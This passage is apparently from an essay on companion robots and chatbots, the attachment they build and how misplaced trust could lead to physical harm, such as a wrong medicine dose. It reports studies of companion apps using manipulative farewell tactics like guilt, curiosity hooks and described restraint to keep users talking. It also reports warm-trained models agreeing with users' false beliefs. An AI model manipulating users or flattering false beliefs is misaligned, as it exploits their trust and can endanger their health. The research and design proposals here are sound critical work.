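Van Maris and colleagues tested whether these concerns arise in practice. At two retirement villages, a Pepper robot taught older adults about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds in eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. In its emotive version, Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch and moved its arms more for happy topics, and did the opposite for sad topics. Ten people had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one, in either order. Another four had only the neutral version. An experimenter prompted each step of the script by hand.

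The emotive behaviour made little difference. The ten people who met both versions of Pepper didn't differ significantly in how they rated the two for trust, likeability and attachment, though they saw Pepper as more of a social presence than the other four people did and agreed more strongly that they had feelings for it. Attachment didn't grow over the four weeks. Five of the 14 people had low attachment, seven medium and two high, and the two with high attachment already had it after the fourth session.

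People who were more attached to Pepper reported more trust in it, averaging 2.75 out of 5 in the low-attachment group, 3.25 in the medium group and 3.75 in the high group, on a scale that started at 1. This fits the idea that attachment lowers a user's guard, but trusting Pepper may instead have made people fonder of it. The high group had only two people, and nobody tested whether they would have believed Pepper if it had been wrong.

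After the researchers explained emotional deception, three of the 14 participants agreed that Pepper had been deceptive. All three found this acceptable because Pepper would otherwise have seemed too machinelike to be pleasant. Two of them were the highly attached participants. This supports the reply that people can know about the pretence and still enjoy it, but it also means the people most at risk were the least likely to object.

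The study probably underestimates how attached people become to a companion robot at home. Pepper gave short scripted lessons that left little room for personal conversation. Thirteen of the participants were married or in a relationship and reported that they weren't lonely. Van Maris and colleagues cite an earlier study with a different robot, in which people with mild cognitive impairment gave higher ratings on nearly every measure of acceptance and perception.

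Trials of Paro, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it, have measured benefits in care homes. In a 2013 trial by Robinson and colleagues with 40 residents in New Zealand, loneliness fell over 12 weeks among those who spent time with Paro, compared with those who didn't. Moyle and colleagues' Australian trial, published in 2017, included 415 people with dementia. Some had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal switched off, and others had their usual care. In video recordings, people with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than people with usual care. However, scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

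These results support the claim that a robot can provide real comfort, even if the effect on agitation depends on how researchers measure it. They provide little evidence about trust manipulation, because Paro, the robotic seal, doesn't talk and so can't give residents bad advice. A robot that combined Paro's appeal with advice about medication would be riskier, but these trials didn't test anything like that.

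### Chatbot evidence: appeals when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, so an app can often detect that its most engaged users are about to go.

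The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps, using the language model GPT-4o to play the user for four exchanges before saying farewell. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, tempted the user with something interesting, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

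To find out whether the tactics work on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply varied at random, and participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes:

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
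| A protest that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than the plain goodbye did. The hint worked by making people curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment explained the effect. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later.

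The finding most relevant to a user's guard is that, after only 15 minutes, people spoke politely to a program that had just tried to stop them from leaving. The experiment can't show what attachment adds, because nobody had time to form much of it. After a year, guilt might affect users more, or they might have learned to ignore the pleading.

### Chatbot evidence: a month of daily conversations

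In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Adding the vector made the model express emotions, claim life experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed government policy.

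On scales from 0 to 100, people who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and 10 points better understood, than people who used a distant version. Their reliance, which covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, was 2.7 points higher, and their willingness to disclose personal information was 2.5 points higher. The topic affected reliance and disclosure more than the chatbot's style did. Compared with policy discussions, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points and disclosure by 6.7. A robot that asks about a user's worries every day might therefore increase reliance more than one that merely sounds affectionate.

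People also rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Meanwhile, their sadness at parting grew, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and found it in 23% of participants. About one more person developed it for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one.

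After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions produced no detectable benefit for emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People felt slightly better right after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. The results also weaken the objection that users know they are talking to a machine. A month with a relationship-seeking version, unlike a single conversation, moved participants about 5 points towards believing that AI is conscious, though most still believed it is not.

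Fang and colleagues ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less social with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. This was a correlation, because people chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

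For the same amount of use, people who spoke with ChatGPT, including those who heard the expressive voice, were slightly less dependent on it than people who typed. This advantage faded with heavier use. Fang and colleagues also found that people with more trust in the chatbot tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, which resembles the link between trust and attachment among Pepper's users.

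The two trials seem to have conflicting results on personal conversations, but they used different comparisons and measures. In Kirk's trial, personal conversations increased reliance, measured by whether people acted on the chatbot's advice, compared with policy debates. In Fang's trial, they were associated with slightly less dependence, measured by distress without the chatbot, than conversations on any topic the user liked, which may also have included plenty of personal matters.

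### Chatbot evidence: warmer models and false beliefs

Warmth can affect the machine's answers as well as the user's feelings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five language models on real conversations in which the replies had been rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then tested the original and warm versions, without human users, on questions with known answers, including medical ones.

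The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. When users said they were sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm versions were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Their error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion, compared with 6.8 points higher when the user expressed neither.

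Other side effects of the extra training don't seem to explain this. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on blunt, unemotional versions of the same conversations, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. A maker that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

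In the medicine case, the woman might tell the robot that she is miserable and dizzy, and that half a tablet must surely be enough. Her message would combine emotion with a false belief, the combination that produced the most errors. If the robot agreed, she would be unlikely to doubt it, because she would be hearing her own opinion from a sympathetic voice. Her trust would be misplaced even though the robot had not pressured her.

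### Which chatbot findings should carry over to a robot

The finding about warm models should carry over to robots most directly, because it concerns the text a model produces. A robot that speaks through a similar model would make the same errors. The size of the effect is less certain, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer ones have long surpassed, and because a maker can limit a robot to approved answers about medicines.

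Emotional appeals probably work for robots too, at least at first. Xu and colleagues found that an appeal to the robot Misty's happiness kept people on their feet longer than an appeal to their own health. Unlike an app, a robot at home can speak first, and a mobile one could follow its user to the door. But Misty's requests became less effective after a week, and a user can end a conversation with a robot by walking out of the room without a word.

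It is harder to know whether the growing attachment would carry over to robots. The older adults with Pepper showed no growth in attachment over four weeks, but they spent about an hour with it in total, compared with roughly two or three hours for people in Kirk's trial. They also heard about ancient monuments instead of discussing their lives. A robot that shares someone's home for a year would provide far more contact than either study, and its users might be lonelier. These differences suggest that its users would become more attached, but nobody has measured this in a comparable trial.

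The most important gap in the evidence is whether attachment leads people to make bad decisions. Kirk's participants reported acting on the chatbot's advice more often, but the trial didn't test whether they followed wrong advice. Some robot studies offer evidence against this link. Warmth did not significantly raise compliance in Wang and colleagues' study, and in Topoglu and colleagues' study, an expressive Pepper robot lost its influence once it argued badly, just as a motionless one did. However, those participants had only just met their robots, and the argument here is about people who have lived with one for months.

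*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University suspect harmless encouragement from chatbots can gradually build an attachment that makes people more open to harmful suggestions. To study this, they are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. They have no results yet. Court cases can show how a harmful relationship developed but not how common such relationships are, and simulated users can't become attached.

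*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) presents a Stanford report from September 2026 that leaves the overall effect of chatbot companions open. The report, which came out of a workshop Stanford organised with the AI company Anthropic, lists reduced loneliness and practice in social skills alongside dependency, isolation and manipulation. It also describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". If that holds for robots, an assistive robot that a family bought only for reminders can become a companion once its user starts confiding in it.

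### Who gains from attachment, and who can end it

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer and keep coming back. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this may explain the manipulative goodbyes. Flourish, the one app where none were found, sold no premium extras and belongs to a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit. That fits the explanation, but one app is weak evidence. How an app makes money doesn't neatly predict the behaviour either, since PolyBuzz and Chai both carried advertising but had the highest and lowest rates among the other five apps.

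Companies that manipulate users might lose customers, but this pressure would mostly remove the crude tactics. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, and needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. Hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people in the app longest, and only 4% of those who answered the hint reacted negatively. A company that followed its sales figures could therefore keep using such hints after it stopped pleading with users to stay.

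Training can produce the same result without anyone planning it. Developers often train models on people's preferences in single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions have their greatest advantage in the first session. The medium-strength version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, so a developer who chose the version people liked best would also choose the one they found hardest to give up.

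Makers of companion robots face a similar temptation, though a company that sells a robot once gains less from each extra hour of use than one that charges every month. They also sell affection openly. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that such a robot "will love you unconditionally". Altoona Mirror's *Sony’s dog robot offers companionship* (2026) reports that Sony staff don't use words like "product" or "reboot" when they talk about the robotic dog Aibo. The maker's interests conflict with the user's when it profits from keeping someone engaged who would be better off calling a friend. Engagement isn't harmful in itself, since people have to use a companion robot to get any comfort from it.

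The maker can also change or end the relationship at any time. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the relationship only appears to involve two parties, because the company decides how the companion behaves. In February 2023, for example, Replika's maker removed sexual role-play through an update, and users described their companions as cold or as "a different person". They couldn't take their objections to anyone within the relationship, because the companion hadn't made the decision and the company wasn't part of the conversation.

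Lange argues that outsiders have only partial influence over human relationships. A care agency can move a favourite carer to another town, but it can't rewrite her personality overnight, and she can protest, resign or write a letter. A company can determine a companion's character, alter it and terminate the companion altogether. Lange concludes that it is wrong to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship when a company has this much control, unless other considerations outweigh the wrong.

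This also better explains the betrayal that users report. Even if a robot can't betray anyone because it has no interests of its own, the company that encouraged the trust does have interests. However, the power to revise a companion isn't always harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate harmful ideas, then used the same power to withdraw it within days. Makers also need this power to correct a medicine robot's dosing advice.

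Lange's cases all involve chatbots, but robots can depend on their makers in the same way. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after failing to raise money. It made Moxie, a small talking robot that helped children practise social skills. Moxie relied on the company's online services for its conversations, so Embodied warned families that the robot would stop working. Software released later let owners with some technical skill run Moxie from their own computers. In *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?*, Rowlands (2026) recommends a magazine feature that asks whether AI companion toys for neurodivergent children can deliver over the long term.

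Sony discontinued Aibo more gently. In June 2026, it announced that it would stop selling the robot dog in Japan once stocks ran out but would continue to provide parts and repairs (The Straits Times, *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan*, 2026). By November, the robots had sold out and were no longer in production, according to the Altoona Mirror. Owners can therefore keep their Aibos, at least while Sony maintains the services the robots use.

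Losing a robot can harm even people who never became attached to it. Leineweber and colleagues include useful robots going out of service among their hazards. If the woman's medicine robot depended on a company that closed, she would lose its companionship and its reminders on the same day, perhaps long after she had stopped keeping her own list.

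## How misplaced trust becomes physical harm

Nothing alerts the woman when she stops checking her medicine robot's advice. The reminders still come, she still takes her tablets, and no harm follows until the robot makes a mistake. If the robot instead went silent because its maker had closed, she would notice within a day and could look for the pharmacist's list.

### The user as the last check

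Many companion robots can't carry out their own advice. ElliQ can remind a user to take a tablet but can't give it to her. A wrong reminder therefore causes physical harm only if she acts on it, which makes her own judgement the last check against that harm.

A user may catch the error caused by a single malfunction, but trust manipulation makes her less likely to catch any later error, whether it comes from a software bug, a relative who typed in the wrong time or an intruder. This is the main argument for treating trust manipulation as the deeper cyber-physical risk. A robot can report a flat battery or a lost connection, but it usually can't detect that its user has stopped reading the label on the box.

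Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One wrote that overreliance, unlike technical failures, "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". The comment was about whole societies handing decisions to AI, but it also makes sense for one person at home with a robot. If she stops checking what it does, she finds fewer errors, which gives her more reason to believe there are none.

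Some malfunctions also last. Li and colleagues warn that a robot may keep behaving unsafely if somebody corrupts its memory. But an engineer may be able to restore the memory from a backup, which isn't possible with a user's habits.

### Counting the errors that get through

A short calculation shows how much the user's checking can matter:

errors that get through = pieces of advice × error rate × share of errors the user misses

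Suppose a robot gives a user 1,000 pieces of advice, which takes about 16 months at two a day. If 2% are wrong and the user misses 20% of the errors, 4 errors go unnoticed. If an improved robot is wrong only 1% of the time, but the user trusts it so much that she misses 80% of its errors, 8 go unnoticed, which leaves her worse off even though the robot makes half as many errors.

| Error rate | Errors in 1,000 pieces of advice | Share the user misses | Errors that get through |
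|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 100% | 4 |

These numbers are only illustrations. When the robot's error rate halves, the user still benefits if the share of errors she misses less than doubles. She starts by missing 20%, so the result reverses if she ends up missing less than 40%. That share can rise at most fivefold, to 100%, so a robot with an error rate below 0.4% leaves her better off even if she never checks anything.

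The calculation assumes that the robot gives the same amount of advice in each case, that all errors are equally serious, and that the user is equally likely to miss any of them. The first assumption probably makes the improved robot look safer than it is, because people may consult a robot more once they trust it. The last may do the same, because makers tend to fix obvious errors first, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Another of Saeri's experts argued that because generative AI systems are nearly accurate, people lose their suspicion and "end up trusting them for everything".

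But a jump from 20% to 80% may be unrealistic. In Ullrich and colleagues' cat-feeding study, the share of days on which people didn't check rose only from about 54% in the first week to 67% in the third. If missed errors rose in the same proportion, halving the robot's error rate would still help the user a great deal. The study covered only 28 imaginary days, so it can't show how far checking would fall over a year.

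### From a wrong dose to an injury

The robot's advice about half a tablet is plausible because blood-pressure medicine can cause unsteadiness, and a doctor might agree with it. But a doctor would normally measure the woman's blood pressure first. The robot may have misread the way she walked, or its language model may just have produced a likely-sounding sentence.

She cuts the tablet in half. Over the following days her blood pressure may rise without her feeling anything, and if this continues for months, her risk of a stroke rises too. Harm can come much sooner if the robot repeats a reminder and she takes a second dose, because her blood pressure may drop within hours. She might then feel faint when she gets up at night, fall and break a hip.

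A missed medication error doesn't usually lead to injury, because other people can still catch it. The user's daughter might count the tablets, a nurse might take her blood pressure, or the pharmacist might notice that a month's supply has lasted two months. Many single wrong doses probably do no lasting harm. But if the daughter bought the robot so she could stop phoning every evening, it has also weakened one of these checks.

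*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a corporate document that lists physical harm among the possible results of overreliance on AI. The document's example is a doctor who accepts an incorrect AI output, so even people with medical training can rely on AI too much.

### From wrong directions to a fall

A robot can also lead someone into danger by telling them where to go. *If I Can See You* explored this through interviews with 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions. The participants kept diaries for three weeks, and then the researchers showed most of them their own photos with the companion added by generative AI. Participants imagined seeing the companion through mixed-reality glasses, which place virtual figures in the wearer's real surroundings.

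One participant said that if the companion pointed the wrong way, "I might follow without questioning it". He imagined it leading him away from an exit in an emergency, towards a hot surface at home, or into traffic. Another thought that wrong directions at home would have fairly minor consequences, such as tripping over a carpet or a dumbbell. Tripping over a carpet can be a serious accident for a frail 85-year-old, but this participant was under 25, and only two of the 17 participants were 65 or older.

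The companion could also cause an accident without giving any wrong advice. Some participants didn't want to see it while they were cooking or driving, because it might distract them.

Wrong directions differ from wrong doses mainly in how much time and information the user has. The woman may have weeks to ask someone about her tablets, but she can't see her blood pressure rising. She can see a flight of stairs for herself, but has only a second or two to react. If she falls, she will probably realise that the robot was wrong, whereas she may never connect a stroke with its advice about half a tablet.

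The interviews may overstate the danger from physical robots. A virtual figure can float across a gap in the pavement, but a wheeled robot leading the way has to cover the same ground as the user and may get stuck first. Other people can also see a physical robot and call out a warning. Neither protection helps much when a robot only points or gives spoken directions to someone who is alone.

### Whether safety models have a place for the user

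Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, survey the safety of AI systems that act in the physical world, and trace how a fault in one part of a robot leads to harm elsewhere. They divide such systems into four layers:

- **Physical interaction:** sensors, motors and power supply.
- **System and middleware:** the operating system and the software that carries messages between components.
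- **Algorithm and decision:** the software that interprets sensor data, makes plans and controls movement.
- **Cloud, edge and data:** remote services, training data and software updates.

Feng and colleagues argue that faults rarely stay in the layer where they start. In one of their examples, false sensor signals make the decision software detect an obstacle that isn't there, and the robot brakes suddenly. In another, interference with the system's internal messages makes a motor exceed its safe limits. In a third, contaminated training data creates a hidden flaw that appears much later, when the robot encounters a particular scene. All three faults end in the physical layer, which Feng and colleagues describe as the last line of defence against physical harm.

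The advice about half a tablet leads to harm in a different way. A mistake in the data or decision layer makes the robot say the wrong thing, though its loudspeaker works perfectly, and the woman cuts the tablet herself. An emergency stop or a limit on motor force can't help, because the robot hasn't made a dangerous movement.

None of the four layers in this architecture covers the user's judgement. Feng and colleagues require a robot's reasoning to be intelligible to humans, but they propose measuring this by how well engineers can trace the robot's actions back to its inputs. A robot could score well on that measure even if its user never noticed an error. Their other measures include how fast hardware safety stops respond and how often the robot recovers from faults. They present the four layers as one useful way to analyse a robot, not the only one, so somebody could add the user without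 abandoning the existing layers.

Engineers who count on a tired or ill user to catch errors may build a less safe robot and then blame the user for missing an error. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave users at most moderate responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and assigned most of it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. It seems best to include the user's judgement when estimating the risk, but not to count on it as a safeguard.

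*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models the relationship between humans and AI on physical, psychological and social layers. In its simulations, both too little and too much governance led to bad outcomes. But the theory is about whole societies, and Chakraborty has tested it only in simulations, so it offers little help in finding the weak point in a medicine robot.

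### Who inherits the trust a robot has earned

In Guo and Yang's formula, the woman's trust reached 0.94 after 30 correct reminders. That number doesn't change when someone else takes control of the robot, so a new owner, care provider or intruder would start with her trust at 0.94 without having given any correct reminders.

Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Social Triad Model* that people's trust in a robot depends partly on their trust in its deployer, the person or organisation they hold responsible for it. They compare three attempts to run the same study, in which participants would guide a robot arm to pull bolts out of narrow tubes. University volunteers saw little risk. Workers at a manufacturing firm feared that the firm would use poor scores to decide whom to lay off, but they became willing to take part after workshops with the researchers and assurances that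 the firm wouldn't see individual results. The study never went ahead at a second firm, which was in a dispute with its union over automation.

The robot arm and the task were the same each time, so the workers' suspicion of their employers probably explains much of the difference. These cases show distrust spreading from a deployer to a robot. If trust spreads the same way, a robot recommended by the woman's doctor would start with some of the doctor's authority, even if the doctor had never tested its advice. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested their model.

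They also warn that a robot's simulated kindness can hide the deployer's intentions. In a workshop, 11 people aged 18 to 30 built Lego models of care robots and told stories about them. One participant imagined a robot that employees could confide in. When the researchers asked the group to reverse the tone of their stories, another participant pointed out that a manager might exploit what such a robot had learned. People can evidently think about the deployer when prompted, but a user chatting with a friendly robot may have no such prompt.

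A deployer can misuse inherited trust without hacking the robot. Suppose the medicine robot's new owner earns a commission on food supplements and has the robot recommend one at breakfast. If the supplement interacts badly with the woman's blood-pressure tablets, she could be physically harmed. Something similar has happened with chatbots, though without the physical harm. Freire and colleagues describe a companion app that some users became romantically attached to, and that in some cases sold them services or collected their personal data.

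*ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that accompany people in daily life, suggests that influence counts as support or manipulation depending on whether it is transparent, whether the user endorses it, whether she can reverse it, and whose interests it serves. Promoting the supplement would probably fail on the last point, and also on the first unless the robot disclosed the commission.

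An intruder would take over the robot's familiar voice and its place in the woman's routine, so a false reminder might sound like any other. She would have trouble telling an attack from a faulty update, and her tablets would be equally wrong in both cases. Feng and colleagues write that accidents and attacks involving robots in general can have the same physical consequences. Most criminals would presumably be more interested in her bank details than in her medicines, so physical injury may not be the most likely result of a break-in. But an intruder could still injure her by accident by damaging her medicine schedule while looking for something else.

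### How much of the danger comes from trust

The argument so far shows how misplaced trust could injure someone, but not how often it does. Few injuries may be documented, either because few occur or because nobody traces them to the robot. If the woman falls after taking a double dose, the hospital may record only the fall, and her family may attribute it to her age. A low count would therefore be weak evidence that the danger is small, though no evidence that it is large.

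In chatbot research, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) counted 21 instances in which users' trust in an AI companion's judgement occurred alongside relational harm rather than physical injury. The count doesn't show that trust caused the harm.

For a mobile robot, ordinary falls and collisions may matter more than bad advice. A heavy robot can hurt a frail person by bumping into her or stopping where she will trip over it at night, whether or not she trusts it. A small tabletop robot can hardly knock anyone over, so bad advice may be the main way it could injure someone. Trust can also make falls and collisions more likely, because a person who trusts a robot to keep out of her way may stop watching where it goes.

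Checking can also do harm if it leads people to reject good advice. Suppose that the careful user in the first calculation, who missed 20% of errors, also rejects 5% of the robot's correct advice. The more trusting user, who missed 80%, rejects only 1%:

| | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Careful user, robot wrong 2% of the time | 4 | 49 |
| Trusting user, robot wrong 1% of the time | 8 | about 10 |

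The careful user avoids four errors but rejects 39 more pieces of good advice. She is better off only if following wrong advice does about ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. That could easily be true if the robot's errors are double doses and she occasionally refuses a vitamin pill, but it would probably be false if she skipped a heart medicine she badly needed.

*ComBodied Agents* also objects to treating reliance itself as the problem. Many people legitimately need help, and the paper says the risk begins when that help stops building or preserving their own abilities. Someone with severe memory loss may already miss almost every error, so manipulating her trust would remove little protection, and a more accurate robot would help her more than preventing the manipulation would. The argument that manipulation removes a safeguard applies best to someone who could still catch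 errors but has stopped looking for them.

### How experts rank overreliance

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks from AI. One was "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence, exploitation of people's trust, and inappropriate use of AI in situations such as medical emergencies.

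Overreliance came eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th by expected severity over the next five years. The two rankings came from different groups, because all the experts could choose any risk as a top concern but rated severity only for risks within their expertise. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have come to mind more easily, or that experts worried about harms the severity scale didn't fully capture.

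The scale fits this kind of harm poorly. Its highest level for physical harm starts at more than a million deaths, while severe injuries without any deaths count as "minor", so thousands of broken hips could rate as minor if nobody died. The low severity ranking suggests that experts see overreliance as less likely than most other AI risks to cause a disaster, but we can infer little from it about the danger to one person who takes tablets on a robot's advice.

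In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI, with a median of 4 out of 5. The rating covers all AI in health care, so we can't tell from it how much robots contribute. The researchers caution that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and may have been more worried than other experts.

The experts disagreed about who should act. They mostly rated developers and governance bodies as having the main responsibility for AI risks, but one argued that companies that buy or license AI models can ignore even effective ways of reducing overreliance, and often have reasons to. A care provider that wants residents to accept a robot's reminders quickly might be reluctant to add a step that makes them stop and check.

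## Design that respects the user's boundaries

A care provider that wants quick compliance is unlikely to add a checking step unless somebody has already decided that certain advice needs one. Boundary-respecting design makes such decisions in advance, before a household has come to trust the robot. For the woman's medicine robot, the five main kinds of boundary might look like this:

| Boundary | What it settles | A possible rule |
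|---|---|---|
| Role | What the robot may advise on | It reads out the prescription but never suggests a dose |
| Emotional | What closeness it may claim or invite | It can be cheerful, but it never says that it misses her |
| Spatial | Where it may go and when it may touch | It stays out of the bedroom unless she calls it |
| Data | What it may remember and share | It forgets conversations after a week unless she asks it to keep them |
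| Decisional | Whose consent a change needs | Any change to a medicine needs the prescriber's approval |

Some design rules protect users whatever they believe about the robot. For example, a robot whose software can't suggest a dose can't talk someone into taking half a tablet. A warning that the robot may be wrong helps only if the user notices it and acts on it. People who overtrust a robot have often stopped noticing such warnings, so rules that don't depend on the user's attention deserve more weight.

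### Limits on advice and decisions

A robot that only reads out a stored schedule is easy to keep within its role. A robot that speaks through a language model can answer almost any question, so its maker has to add limits. For example, a separate program could check each sentence before the robot says it and block any that suggests changing a medicine.

A strict filter might also hold back something useful. If the woman really was unsteady when the robot suggested half a tablet, somebody ought to know. The robot could have told her that she seemed unsteady and offered to ring the surgery, so that someone with her medical records could decide about the tablet.

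*ComBodied Agents* starts with a similar case, an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. Software can send another reminder and a robot can fetch the tablets, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided not to take it. The paper proposes that an agent choose only among actions that fit the user's consent, her stated limits and the risk. The options always include doing nothing, asking a question, asking for confirmation and referring the matter to someone else. After a missed dose, the medicine robot might ask the woman whether she meant to skip it.

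The decisional boundary concerns who has the final say. Andriella and colleagues use "personalisation" to mean that a robot builds a model of a particular user and adjusts itself to fit her. Their proposals for doing this responsibly draw on three workshops and on debates among 16 experts. They want users and carers to be able to review, understand and override what the robot does. They also want a person to approve some behaviour before the robot starts it, such as encouraging the user to do what it has worked out is best for her. Because the user doesn't request each adjustment, she may not realise there is anything to override.

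To catch small changes that add up, the robot could keep a copy of the original prescription and show the total difference from it whenever anyone proposes a change. Once the difference passed a limit the pharmacist had set, the woman's agreement alone would no longer be enough to approve a change.

A user's wishes can also conflict with her needs. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a person with diabetes who wants to eat many popsicles. They propose that users, ethicists and experts in the field agree in advance on what the robot should do, and they warn that users will feel controlled if the robot keeps overriding them. The medicine robot can reasonably refuse to recommend skipping a tablet, but it should not lock away the user's biscuits.

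### Limits on movement and memory

A tabletop robot hardly needs a spatial boundary, but one that brings tablets with an arm does. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, express one part of it as a safety margin:

margin = 1 − (contact force ÷ highest force allowed for this user and task)

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit for a frail user is 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. A push of 40 newtons leaves a margin of 0.2, while a push of 60 newtons gives −0.2 and breaks the limit. The robot can't predict exactly how hard it will touch someone who may turn or stumble, so Pagliarani and colleagues would let it act only if a cautious estimate of the margin is above zero. Otherwise, it would use a preset response, such as stopping. This margin covers blunt contact, and pinching or sharp edges need their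 own limits.

A force limit protects the woman even if she has stopped watching where the robot goes. But a robot that stopped whenever she came near could not hand her a cup. Pagliarani and colleagues also want a robot's movements to show people what it is about to do, such as whether an arm will hand over the cup or put it down. They warn against relying on a soft exterior, because softness makes a robot look gentle without guaranteeing that it limits its force. In one caregiving study they cite, a single brief interaction with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots.

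Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 US adults about a home robot that combined features from five existing products. Participants wanted tangible privacy controls and a signal whenever the robot was collecting data. They wanted a robot used by a child to ask permission each time it used the child's data. They also expected the US health-privacy law HIPAA to cover a robot used for medical purposes, although it currently does not. The participants averaged 46 years old and had to imagine what an older user would want, so frail users may have different priorities.

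A camera shutter would give the woman one tangible control, but Andriella and colleagues argue that the distinctive harm comes less from what a robot records than from what it infers. *ComBodied Agents* proposes that users be able to see which facts they stated and which the system inferred, correct both, and set rules about what it must not remember. The medicine robot's record might then list "You told me you slept badly" as a stated fact and "I judged from your walk that you were unsteady" as an inference. The woman could correct the inference by explaining that she was wearing new slippers.

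Andriella and colleagues would also ask whether the robot needs to personalise its behaviour. To give reminders, it needs the woman's schedule and perhaps her usual bedtime, but not her opinion of her son-in-law. Deleting old information protects her privacy and stops the robot from treating her as the person she was a year ago. They add that a robot can reveal private information when it speaks, since a visitor may overhear a reminder. A neutral chime would solve this, though the robot would have to detect the visitor first.

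### Showing confidence task by task

A screen that showed the robot's record for each task separately could discourage the woman from trusting its advice about doses just because its reminders are reliable. The screen might show that 598 of the last 600 reminders were correct, and that the robot has no record on doses and doesn't give advice about them.

The reported confidence has to be accurate too. If a robot says it is 90% confident on 200 occasions and is right on 150 of them, its success rate is 75%, so a user who believes the display will overtrust the robot by 15 percentage points. Pagliarani and colleagues want makers to check confidence estimates against observed accuracy, and note that how a system presents its confidence affects how people use it.

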